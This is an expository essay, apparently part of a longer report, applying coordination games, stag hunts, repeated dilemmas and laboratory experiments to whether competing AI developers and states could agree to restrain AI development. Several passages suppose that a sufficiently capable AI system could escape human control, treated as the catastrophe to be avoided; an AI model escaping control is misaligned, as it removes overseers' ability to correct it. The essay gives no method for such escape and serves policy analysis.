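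Rubinstein considered the result a paradox and found it hard to imagine that a person who saw 17 messages on the screen would still choose the safe action. People seldom follow a chain of reasoning that far, and a developer that expects its rival to stop after a few steps has good reason to restrain itself. But the result does not depend on the odd details of the exchange. *Faulty Communication* shows that it also holds with more realistic timing and in larger groups that meet in public but never all at once.

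Who informs whom matters more. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way. Suppose a testing institute emails both developers whenever it finds danger, and each email has a 1 percent chance of failing. A developer that receives the warning is 99 percent sure that its rival has it too. With the payoffs from the running example, both developers could show restraint even if up to a third of the emails failed. Mutual racing would still be an equilibrium, but no longer the only one.

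### A small error in what each player sees

Doubt can have the same effect when both players examine the situation independently and see it almost identically. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) studies games whose payoffs come from a random draw that each player observes with a small error.

Suppose that hunting stag pays 4 if both do it and 0 alone, while hunting hare pays x for certain. The value of x can fall anywhere in a wide range that extends below 0 and above 4. Each player gets a private reading of x that may be off by up to 0.1 in either direction. If both knew x exactly, there would be two equilibria for every x between 0 and 4. The small errors leave only one way to play, which successive elimination reveals:

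1. A player whose reading is below 0 hunts stag, because hare is worth less than even a failed stag hunt. A player whose reading is above 4 hunts hare.
2. A player whose reading is exactly 0 knows that the other's reading is equally likely to be higher or lower. There is at least an even chance that the other hunts stag, so stag is worth at least 2 and hare is worth 0. The player hunts stag, and the same calculation holds for readings up to about 0.15.
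3. Since both players now hunt stag below 0.15, it becomes safe to do so up to about 0.27, then 0.38, and so on. The process ends at 2, where an even chance of 4 is worth exactly as much as the hare.
4. The same thing happens from the top. At a reading of 4, there is at least an even chance that the other player hunts hare, so stag is worth at most 2. Hare hunting spreads down to about 3.85, then further, until it also reaches 2.

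Players therefore hunt stag only when their reading is below 2, although both would do better hunting stag at any value of x up to 4. If x is 3, both readings lie between 2.9 and 3.1. Both players can see that hunting stag together would earn each about 1 more, yet both hunt hare. Smaller errors add rounds to the elimination but do not move the cutoff.

The cutoff is also the point where risk dominance switches between the stag hunt and the hare hunt, since a player who leaves the stag hunt loses 4 − x and one who leaves the hare hunt loses x. Van Damme and Carlsson prove that this holds for two-player games with two moves in general. A similar game built around the running example's payoffs would therefore end in racing. T and P would each have to fall by more than half a point to change that.

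The result depends on the remote possibility that the other player has a reason to hunt hare no matter what. Morris and Shin call this a "grain of doubt" and note that van Damme has linked it to Schelling's analysis of surprise attacks. They also point out that a player can make the same choice without carrying out the elimination, by treating the other's two moves as equally likely and picking the better reply.

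The result rests on strong assumptions. The players have to know how large each other's errors can be, which Morris and Shin admit is hard to defend literally. Van Damme and Carlsson also show that other forms of uncertainty about payoffs can lead to very different results.

### Public and private information

Private errors hurt coordination because each player has to guess what the other saw. Morris and Shin add a public estimate that both players see, and know that both see. In the stag hunt above, suppose a public report estimates x with a standard deviation of 0.4, while each private reading has a standard deviation of 0.08. The private reading is much more precise, so a player estimating x should give the report about 4 percent of the weight.

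The report still has a large effect on what the players do. If it puts x at 1.8, they hunt stag whenever their own best estimate is below about 2.26. If it puts x at 2.2, they do so only below about 1.74. A player who privately thinks x is 2 therefore hunts stag after one report and hare after the other. The report hardly changes anyone's estimate of x but shifts what each player expects the other to have seen. Morris and Shin measure this with a "publicity multiplier", which compares the report's full effect with the effect it would have through the player's own estimate alone. It is about 35 here when the report puts x at 2.

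Once the standard deviation of the private readings exceeds about 0.14, the elimination no longer leaves a single answer for every report. When the report is close to 2, mutual stag hunting and mutual hare hunting can both be equilibria again. Good public information therefore makes the better outcome possible where private information had ruled it out, but does not guarantee it. Very accurate private information brings back the cutoff of 2. Where racing is risk-dominant, two developers with excellent tests of their own might find it harder to hold back than two who rely on a shared, mediocre test.

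Morris and Shin's evidence for the effect of publicity comes mostly from markets. They cite Michael Chwe's work on advertising during the Super Bowl, where slots are unusually expensive per viewer. The advertisers tend to sell products that people prefer to buy if others do, such as the Apple Macintosh or beer, rather than products like batteries. This fits the theory, though Morris and Shin call it an indirect test.

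### Stag hunts in the laboratory

Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, tested whether the amount a player loses by choosing the worse reply affects how people play. They had 192 people play for 75 periods in groups of eight, with partners changing at random. Each group played one of three games, which differed in the size of this loss. All three had a critical belief of 80 percent, so hare was risk-dominant in each. The shares of stag in the table come from the combined data of Dal Bó and colleagues, and the first row includes 64 people from a later experiment with the same game.

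| Both hunt stag | Hare against stag | Both hunt hare | Stag against hare | Stag in period 1 | Stag in period 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 42 | 12 | 0 | 75% | 71% |
| 45 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 70% | 55% |
| 45 | 35 | 40 | 0 | 53% | 31% |

In all three games, most people began by hunting stag, even though hare was the risk-dominant choice. When the other player hunted hare, hunting stag earned less than hunting hare would have. People gave up on stag fastest in the game where this difference was 40 points and most slowly where it was 12. The critical belief cannot explain why, because it is the same in all three games. People seem to learn to play safe more quickly when they lose more points from failed attempts at cooperation.

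In their own experiment, Dal Bó and colleagues varied the critical belief. Seventy students at Brown University played 16 stag hunts at once in each of 15 periods, and never met the same partner twice. Mutual stag always paid 90 points and mutual hare 60. The other two payoffs varied, and one randomly chosen game counted for money, at 35 dollars per 100 points. Six of the games show the pattern:

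| Hare against stag | Stag against hare | Critical belief | Stag in period 1 | Stag in period 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 24% | 84% | 97% |
| 25 | 10 | 43% | 63% | 57% |
| 45 | 20 | 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 10 | 67% | 44% | 10% |
| 85 | 40 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 10 | 91% | 40% | 9% |

The game with a critical belief of 67 percent requires the same trust as the running example. Nearly half of the students hunted stag at first, but only a tenth did at the end. Risk dominance predicts this decline well, but it does worse in the game with a critical belief of 80 percent. Half the students were still hunting stag in the last period of that game, more than in the game with a critical belief of 47 percent, where stag was risk-dominant. Results also varied between sessions of the same game. In the game with a critical belief of 43 percent, over 90 percent of students were hunting stag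 at the end of one session and under 20 percent at the end of another.

Risk aversion does not seem to explain these results. When Dal Bó and colleagues paid other students in chances of winning a fixed prize, which should make them indifferent to risk, behavior hardly changed. The number of games on the screen made a much larger difference. In a game with a critical belief of 62 percent, stag fell from 47 to 20 percent when students played it alongside 15 other games. Among 68 students who played only that game, stag became more common with experience and reached high levels, even though hare was risk-dominant. Adding more moves to the game did not reproduce the decline, which counts against overload as the explanation. Students were more willing, at least at first, to hunt stag in a game when neighboring games on the screen favored it, so expectations may carry over from one game to another.

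The eight earlier experiments, with 970 participants, produced similar results. When hare was risk-dominant, nobody was hunting stag by period 8 in some sessions, while everybody was in others. Laboratory versions of the game with private errors also produce better outcomes than the theory predicts, with many people hunting stag well above the theory's cutoff. Overall, people hunt stag more often as the critical belief falls, but the rate does not change sharply at one half.

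### Two developers who would both slow down

Two developers may both be willing to slow down but unsure how the other rates the danger. In the earlier example with a joint risk of 20 percent, C stood for how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be. A developer was in a stag hunt if it put C between 2.33 and 8. Now suppose each developer estimates C from its own tests, and the two estimates usually differ a little. As before, the numbers are only illustrative.

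By restraining, a developer gains 0.15C − 0.35 if its rival also restrains and loses 0.4 − 0.05C if its rival races. The two amounts are equal when C is 3.75, so restraint is risk-dominant above that value and racing is risk-dominant below it. The elimination works as it did with the hare. A developer that estimates C below 2.33 races whatever its rival does. One that estimates C just above 2.33 would restrain only if it were almost certain that its rival would too, but it sees about an even chance that its rival's estimate is lower than its own, so it also races. Repeating this argument extends racing to all estimates below 3.75. Similarly, a developer that estimates C above 8 restrains whatever its rival does, and the same argument extends restraint down to 3.75.

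If both estimates are close to 3, the developers race even though each would have restrained with a rival it trusted. This happens if each can imagine a rival slightly less worried than itself, who imagines one less worried still, even when neither suspects the other of being reckless. If both estimates are close to 4, the same kind of doubt favors restraint. Restraint then fails only if each developer suspects that the other sees the danger very differently, for example if each thinks it more likely than not that its rival puts C below 2.33.

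Which evidence would help depends on the developers' estimates of C. If their estimates are close to 3, they would benefit from tests whose results both see, and know that both see, because an accurate shared estimate could make mutual restraint an equilibrium again. More precise private tests would not help unless they raised both estimates above 3.75. If their estimates are close to 4, each developer needs to learn how the other rates the danger. A shared estimate of C could even do some harm in this case, because it would make mutual racing an equilibrium again where small private differences had ruled it out.

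### From students to companies and states

These experiments leave out most of what complicates a decision about AI. The students saw the payoffs on their screens, so their only doubt was about each other. Developers and governments also have to guess the payoffs and what others think the payoffs are. That probably makes restraint harder for them than coordination was for the students.

States also have more at stake than the subjects of these experiments. Nobody in Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment could leave with less than 10 dollars, while a government may believe that holding back alone would put its survival at risk. In Battalio and colleagues' experiment, people gave up on cooperation sooner when failure cost them more. If states behave the same way, they might give up very quickly. They also compete over trade, chips and territory at the same time, and distrust from those disputes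 could spill over into AI. The effect of neighboring games on a screen is only weak evidence for this, though one would expect such spillover.

Other differences favor companies and states, which know who their rivals are and deal with them for years. Dal Bó and colleagues noticed that among earlier experiments with a critical belief of 80 percent, stag was more common where the same two people could expect to meet more often. Companies and states can also investigate each other, which anonymous students could not do.

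Marginal Revolution's *Is it harder for high-caste men to coordinate?* (2014) describes an experiment by Brooks, Hoff and Pandey in which high-caste and low-caste men in India played repeated stag hunts. The high-caste men were less likely to settle on the better equilibrium. After hunting stag alone, they were 29 percentage points less likely to keep trying. Brooks and colleagues suggest that high-caste men took the loss as an insult. If social standing can change how people respond to the same payoffs, national pride or a history of broken agreements might too.

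The percentages from student experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often companies or states would restrain themselves. The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over, since cooperation became rarer as the required trust rose in both the earlier experiments and the new one. The decline over time is harder to apply, because students could fail, watch others fail and try again dozens of times, whereas developers may get only a few attempts at a serious limit. Developers may behave more like students in the first period, when many still tried for the stag, than like those in the fifteenth.

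## When many companies or countries must cooperate

The stag hunts examined so far had two players, but frontier AI involves several American companies, several Chinese ones, and their governments. In Lewis's version of the hunt, a single deserter loses the stag for everyone, and the more hunters there are, the more likely that at least one will desert.

To extend the running example, suppose that a limit on AI development works only if all n developers keep to it. A developer that restrains gets 4 if every other developer restrains and 0 if even one of them races. A developer that races gets 3 if all the others restrain and 2 otherwise. The critical belief is still 2/3, but it now applies to the others as a group, so a developer needs at least a 2/3 chance that all of them will hold back. If the others decide independently and each restrains with probability r, this means

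r^(n − 1) ≥ 2/3

With two developers, each must think the other about 67 percent likely to hold back before it will hold back too. The required figure rises to 90 percent with five developers and 96 percent with ten. A developer that thinks each of nine rivals is 90 percent likely to hold back sees only a 39 percent chance that all nine will, so it races.

This assumes that the others' decisions are unrelated, which is rarely true. Suppose that nine rivals will hold back only if a proposed law passes, and that it has a 70 percent chance of passing. The chance that all nine hold back is then also 70 percent, which is high enough to make restraint worthwhile. If each rival decided independently, with the same 70 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all nine would do so is 4 percent. Correlation cannot lower the reliability required of each rival below 2/3, because the chance that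 everyone holds back is never higher than the chance that the least reliable rival does. Companies that answer to one regulator probably behave more alike than a mixed group of American and Chinese developers, which makes their restraint easier to start but also more likely to collapse all at once.

### When some can stay out

A limit may also work if only k of the n developers keep to it. The table shows how reliable each of the nine other developers must be in this case, assuming the same four payoffs and that they decide independently.

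| Developers that must restrain, out of ten | Required reliability of each other developer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 96% |
| 9 | 87% |
| 8 | 77% |
| 7 | 67% |
| 5 | 46% |

If the limit holds even when three of ten developers defect, the ten are no harder to trust than two. But once seven developers restrain, any other developer can race and still enjoy the safety they provide. Racing might then bring it 5, more than the 4 it would get by joining them. In the resulting equilibrium, exactly seven developers restrain and three race. None of the seven wants to leave, because the limit would fail, but all ten would like to be among the three, so deciding who restrains becomes a contest like chicken.

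Sometimes cooperation doesn't require a fixed number of participants, and each one makes restraint a little more attractive to the rest. Suppose there are ten developers, and each gets a payoff of 4 times the share of the others that restrain if it restrains, or 2 plus that share if it races. The two payoffs are equal at a tipping point of two thirds, or six of the nine others. A developer that sees seven others restraining does better by joining them (3.1 against 2.8), which makes restraint more attractive to the next one. A developer that sees only five does better by racing (2.6 against 2.2), which pushes others to race too. Two industries with identical payoffs could end up at opposite extremes because one started with a few more developers restraining.

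### Groups that depend on their weakest member

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested what happens when everyone's contribution is necessary. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the experiments in detail. Students chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to each other, and each round paid, in dollars,

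0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Every common level of effort is an equilibrium, because working harder than the others is wasted effort and working less hard lowers everyone's earnings.

In groups of 14 to 16, students' first choices varied widely, but effort then fell quickly. By the tenth round, 72 percent chose the lowest effort. The students understood the game, because when the experimenters removed the cost of effort, 84 percent chose 7, the highest effort, at once, and 96 percent did so by the fifth round. Effort collapsed again when the experimenters restored the cost.

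These payoffs favor cooperation more than those in the running example. A student who chooses 7 over 1 risks 60 cents to gain 60 cents, so a 50 percent chance that all the others will choose 7 is enough to justify the choice. But if the 14 others choose independently, each must be about 95 percent likely to choose 7 for that chance to reach 50 percent.

Fixed pairs did the opposite with the same payoffs, and 90 percent of the students in them reached the highest effort within seven rounds. In pairs that changed every round, effort showed no clear trend. The fixed pairs therefore probably succeeded partly because students could influence their partner's later choices, not only because the groups were small. The large groups also kept the same members, but one member of fifteen can't raise the minimum by setting a good example.

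*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) combines these results with those of similar experiments. The table shows the lowest effort in each group in the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

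Most of the drop in cooperation occurs when a group grows from two members to three, so even an agreement among three AI companies might be much harder to reach than one between two.

Van Huyck and colleagues also ran games in which pay depended on the group's median effort instead of the lowest, so one timid member could not pull everyone down. Crawford reports that groups of nine settled at whatever median they started with. An AI agreement that can survive a few defections should likewise be sturdier, though its success would still depend on how it begins.

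### Growing a group and raising the reward

If small groups coordinate well and large ones don't, one remedy is to start small. Weber began with pairs of students, let them play for several rounds, and then added others, nearly always one at a time, until twelve were playing, on a schedule everyone knew. In nine sessions, the newcomers had seen the lowest effort chosen in each earlier round. In three of these sessions, the minimum stayed at 7 as the group grew to twelve, and in two more it held at 5 and 3. In the other four, it fell to 1, as it did in all five groups that started with twelve members.

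The newcomers' knowledge of the group's history was essential. In three further sessions they joined without it, and minimum effort had fallen to 1 by the time the group had eight members. The incumbents knew that the newcomers were uninformed, which gave them a reason to doubt even a partner who meant well. The speed of growth seems to matter too. When Weber let four students act as managers and decide how fast their groups should grow, all four expanded too fast, and effort dropped. Two started over, grew their groups more slowly, and reached twelve members with minimums of 6 and 7.

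A few AI developers could begin in the same way, by keeping a public record of restraint that later members could examine. But while Weber's students did nothing as they waited to join, a developer outside an agreement keeps racing, so the founders need a limit that is worth keeping even before others join. Weber also points out that his method does not help a large group that is already stuck in a bad equilibrium, which is closer to the AI industry's current situation.

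In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2004) had groups of four students play the employees of a firm. Each employee chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours and lost 5 points for each of those hours. Everyone received a bonus for each hour worked by the employee who worked least. For the first ten rounds, the bonus was 6 points per hour, so an employee could expect to gain by moving from 0 to 10 hours only if each colleague seemed at least 94 percent likely to do the same. By the end of those rounds, 45 of the 58 firms had at least one employee working zero hours.

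The experimenters then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 points in 48 firms. By round 20, the minimum effort had risen in 33 of them. In firms where the bonus stayed at 6, pausing and restarting the game had no such effect. Surprisingly, larger increases worked no better than small ones. Among the firms that had been stuck at zero, 7 of 24 reached full effort from all four employees with the largest bonus, compared with 8 of 14 with the two smaller bonuses. When the bonus later fell from 14 back to 6, effort dropped sharply but stayed above its starting level, and four of ten firms kept all their gains.

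The change in incentives cannot fully explain this. At a bonus of 14, the required trust in each colleague is still about 71 percent. (Brandts and Cooper give 76 percent, but their payoffs imply the lower figure.) Brandts and Cooper conclude that the increase worked mainly as a signal of when to change. Employees who made a large jump then led their more cautious colleagues to follow.

The running example also suggests that rewards alone won't do much for a large group. If a government raised the payoff for mutual restraint from 4 to 5, perhaps through tax relief, the critical belief would fall from 2/3 to 1/2, but each of ten independent developers would still have to be 93 percent reliable, down from 96. A modest reward might achieve more than these figures suggest if all developers learned about it on the same day. The evidence for this comes from groups of four who could see everything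 their colleagues did, and developers cannot yet see one another's training runs so clearly.

### A danger that begins at an unknown point

In these experiments, everyone knew what success required. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, examined what happens when people must avoid a catastrophe without knowing the threshold that triggers it. They placed 400 students in groups of ten, and each student could contribute up to 20 chips to a common effort. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each, and every chip returned 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed too little, every member lost €15. The students could propose a target and make pledges before contributing, but the pledges were not binding.

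When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, 8 of 10 groups avoided the catastrophe. When the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, groups contributed fewer than 80 chips on average, and no group brought the probability of catastrophe below 80 percent. Students also broke their pledges more often. With a known threshold, 98 percent gave at least as much as they had promised, while with an unknown threshold and a known loss, 82 percent gave less.

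Each student's incentives explain the difference. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the nine other students give 15 chips each. The last student's 15 chips then decide whether the group reaches the threshold. Giving them costs €6 and prevents a loss of €15, so contributing is the best reply.

With a threshold between 100 and 200, the group is certain to be safe only if everyone gives all 20 chips. A student who holds back one expensive chip saves €1. The student loses the chip's 5-cent return and, because catastrophe becomes one percentage point more likely, another 15 cents on average, which leaves a net gain of 80 cents. The chip is worth €2 to the ten students together, but only 20 cents to the one who pays for it. The same reasoning applies to each remaining expensive chip. Once the total has fallen to 100, catastrophe is certain and even the cheap chips no longer repay their cost. The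 uncertain threshold turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because no single contribution clearly makes the difference between safety and catastrophe.

A little uncertainty does not have this effect. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, show that full cooperation remains an equilibrium as long as

width of the uncertain range ≤ X / (c − b)

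where X is each player's loss from catastrophe, c is the cost of an expensive chip and b is its return to the player who buys it. With their payoffs, the limit is 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Behavior changed close to the predicted point. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four of ten groups made themselves completely safe and the other six had at least a 30 percent chance of escape. When it lay between 140 and 160, no group escaped.

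AI resembles the uncertain case in one important respect, since nobody knows at what level of capability a system would escape control. One more training run might be harmless or might cross that threshold, and each developer can tell itself that its next step adds very little risk. Suppose that the danger comes from the most advanced system and that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 100 steps of progress. By the formula, a developer level with its rivals gains from holding back only if it considers catastrophe more than 100 times as bad as one step is good. Ten developers deciding together would hold back if catastrophe were more than ten times as bad for each of them as a step is good. If the ratio is between 10 and 100, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

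The experiments may be too pessimistic about AI, because the students' loss was only 15 times the price of an expensive chip, while a developer that expects an AI catastrophe to kill its own staff might put the ratio in the thousands. Restraint could then remain an equilibrium despite enormous uncertainty about the threshold. But a company that counts only its shareholders' money cannot lose more than it is worth, and one successful step might add a large part of that value, so its ratio could be much lower. The students also agreed on the range of possible thresholds, whereas some AI developers may place the danger far beyond anything they plan to build, and others may doubt that it exists.

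Early warnings could help if they were precise. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which groups of six contributed over ten rounds toward a threshold that could lie anywhere from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that it lay between $108 and $132. They contributed $124 on average, compared with $101 in groups that received no warning. Groups that learned only that it lay between $84 and $156 did not contribute significantly more than those without a warning. Even after the precise warning, only two groups in ten contributed the $132 that guaranteed reaching the threshold. Safety tests that show there is danger but not how close it is may therefore do little to slow a race.

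Governments could instead set a threshold of their own, such as a capability level above which every model must pass an outside test. Developers would at least know what counts as a violation, but they must also face a penalty for it. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that didn't join. If a country would lose more from such restrictions than it gains by free riding, it will want to join as long as enough others do, and the problem is a stag hunt again.

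### Which developers must take part

How much trust an AI limit requires depends heavily on how many developers it must include. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* similarly argues that if a few large emitters, such as China and the United States, must take part to avoid a known threshold, each has a reason to act once it is confident that enough others will. An AI agreement must include any developer that could exceed the limit on its own while the agreement is in force.

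It is easiest to measure how soon trailing developers could catch up for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long these models take to match earlier scores of the best proprietary ones. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The lag varies with the task. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds a longer lag in cyber capabilities, where the best open-weight model comes from another Chinese company, Z.ai. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months for the length of tasks that models can complete.

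The leaders do not seem to be increasing their lead. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research organization Epoch AI that put their lead at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports no visible tendency for proprietary models to pull away.

These figures show roughly how long the leaders could restrain themselves without everyone else. If they stopped completely and Moonshot kept its pace, Moonshot would catch up in about three months. If the leaders continued at half speed, Moonshot would need about six months and Amazon about a year. A two-month delay for safety tests would therefore need only the leaders to cooperate. A one-year moratorium would also need Moonshot, Amazon and probably several others, and because Moonshot is Chinese, it could not be a purely American arrangement.

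The estimates could be wrong in either direction. Trailing developers may learn from the leaders' models and methods, and would then slow down when the leaders did. The leaders may also have stronger unreleased models, so their true lead could be longer. But a comparison of open-weight models leaves out any proprietary developer just behind the leaders, which could catch up sooner.

Who must cooperate also depends on the kind of danger. If the main fear is that the most capable system escapes control, a limit has to cover only the developers who could build such a system. If the fear is that criminals will use AI for cyberattacks, the leaders' restraint stops helping once anyone releases an equally capable open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies. In that case, more developers must cooperate as older capabilities become cheaper to reproduce.

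Including every country or company would close these gaps, but it would require more trust than a frontier limit needs. Most countries have no developer that could break such a limit, so giving each of them the power to block it would only add ways for it to fail. If three leading developers decide independently, they need to consider one another about 82 percent reliable, compared with 96 percent for ten. Membership can also be widened later. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, note that most experts consider small clubs and worldwide negotiations compatible, and that many observers saw a joint announcement by the United States and China as a way to encourage less motivated countries.

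It is therefore better to start with a small group of leaders, provided that their first limit is short or mild enough to last while others race. Bringing in the followers is harder, because they gain the most if the leaders pause without them. An agreement could apply stricter limits only once the followers join, as treaties with minimum-participation clauses do. The leaders would have to persuade them before losing their lead. If the leaders slowed to half speed, they would have about six months before Moonshot caught up.

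## Cooperation over time

AI developers choose between restraint and racing with every new model. If one developer breaks a limit, its rivals may later stop keeping to it too. This prospect can make restraint worthwhile even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose that in each round two players get 3 each if both restrain and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, racing is the best reply to either move. Now suppose that after each round the players meet again with a fixed probability δ, called the continuation probability. They play 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or four if δ is 0.75.

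A player in such a series needs a plan for all of it. One simple plan is to race in every round. Another is to restrain until the other player races, and then to race in every later round. Game theorists call this a trigger strategy, since a single betrayal sets off the punishment. With δ at 0.75, the row player can expect these totals:

| | The other uses the trigger strategy | The other always races |
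|---|---|---|
| **Trigger strategy** | 12 | 3 |
| **Always race** | 8 | 4 |

Two trigger players get 3 in each of four rounds. A player that always races against a trigger player gets 5 once and then 1 in each of the three later rounds. The trigger player gets 0 at first and then 1 in each later round. These totals form a stag hunt with a critical belief of (4 − 3) / ((12 − 8) + (4 − 3)), or 0.20. For other values of δ, the formula becomes

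p* = (1 − δ) / (3δ − 1)

| δ | Average number of rounds | Critical belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 2.2 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

Below 0.5, the trigger strategy cannot sustain restraint, because a player gains by racing even if it is certain that the other will hold back. Above 0.5, restraint is possible, but it is still an equilibrium for both players to always race. Skyrms therefore argues that repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt without solving the problem of cooperation.

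The players must also not know which round will be the last. If they did, both would race in it, since nobody could punish them afterwards. Neither would then have a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round, so both would race from the start.

### Repeated dilemmas in the laboratory

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) tested how well the critical belief predicts behavior. In their experiment, 266 New York University students played many series of prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner for each series. After every round, the series continued with a probability of either 0.5 or 0.75. Defecting alone paid 50 points, mutual defection 25 and cooperating alone 12, while the reward for mutual cooperation varied. The last column gives the approximate share of cooperative choices.

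| Mutual cooperation | δ | Critical belief | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | Not sustainable | 10% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 20% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 20% |
| 48 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 35% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 60% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 75% |

Participants rarely cooperated where cooperation was possible in theory but required a lot of trust. Even with a critical belief of 0.38, which makes cooperation risk-dominant, most choices were uncooperative. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) reached the same conclusion in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey that combines data from 15 experiments with more than 2,000 participants. Cooperation rates were high only where cooperating was a good choice even for a player who seriously doubted that the other would cooperate. The survey also supports comparing just two plans, since most participants seemed to follow one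 of three simple strategies: always defecting, the trigger strategy, or tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move.

Based on this evidence, two developers with the payoffs above would probably fail to cooperate at a δ of 0.55 but would have a good chance of cooperating at a δ of 0.75.

### Mistakes, neighbors and partners

In evolutionary models, members of a population usually choose the best reply to what others have been doing but occasionally make a mistake. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, and Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, showed that as mistakes become very rare, a population playing a stag hunt ends up spending almost all its time in the risk-dominant equilibrium.

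With the running example's payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, racing is risk-dominant. In a population of 30 where everyone restrains, about 10 players have to race by mistake at the same time before racing becomes the best reply for the rest, while about 20 have to restrain by mistake to tip a racing population toward restraint. If each player errs 1 percent of the time, 10 simultaneous mistakes are about 10^20 times as likely as 20. But even 10 would happen only once in about four trillion rounds, so the theorem is a poor guide to what a large population will do in any period that matters.

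A small group can tip much sooner. If one of three restraining developers races by mistake, each of the others sees only half of its rivals restraining, less than the two thirds it needs to keep restraining itself. A single error can therefore end restraint, while at least two developers must err together to start it. In the repeated game, however, mistakes favor cooperation if the future is long enough (δ above 0.6), because the trigger strategy is then risk-dominant.

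The outcome also depends on who meets whom, as Skyrms shows in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*. Imagine a long row of players who each play the running example with their two neighbors. All race except three who stand next to each other. The middle restrainer earns 8 and the outer two earn 4 each, while the racers next to the group earn 5 each. If everyone copies the most successful player within two places, those racers copy the middle restrainer, and restraint spreads by one place in each direction every round. But if everyone calculates the best reply to their neighbors, the outer restrainers switch to racing because only one of their two neighbors restrains, and the middle one soon does too. A company deciding on an expensive limit seems more likely to calculate than to copy.

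Choosing partners can help even more. In a model by Skyrms and Robin Pemantle, people gradually learn whom to visit, and stag hunters come to spend their time with other stag hunters. If people change partners faster than they change strategies, stag hunting can take over. AI developers have less freedom to choose whom they are affected by, since a careless rival's system could harm them even if they avoid that rival.

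Employees can choose which AI company to work for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". However, he is a chief executive describing his own company's strategy, and a practice that attracts staff is probably easier to copy than a slowdown. He also concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead accelerates the field.

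### Whether betrayal can still be answered

Nobody knows the value of δ for AI. It depends on whether a developer or state that discovers a betrayal will still be able to respond, and a decisive lead could take that ability away.

For example, suppose δ is 0.75 in the repeated game above, and a player who races alone in the first round has a probability w of gaining a decisive lead. The leader then gets 5 in every later round, and its rival gets 0. If both players race, neither gains a lead. Always racing against a trigger player is now worth 8 + 12w, and the critical belief becomes (1 + 3w) / (5 − 9w). It rises from 0.20 when w is zero to 0.32 when w is 10 percent and 0.50 when w is 20 percent. If w is more than a third, a player does better by racing even if it is certain that the other is a trigger player.

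AI that speeds up its own development could also lower δ, because more would change in each round. A round lasts as long as a player needs to discover a breach and respond. Suppose this takes three months and δ is 0.75. If progress doubles in speed, three months bring as much change as six did before, so δ falls to 0.75², or about 0.56, and the critical belief rises from 0.20 to 0.64. To keep the critical belief at 0.20, inspectors and rivals would have to discover breaches and respond twice as fast.

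A doubling of this kind may already have happened at one company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

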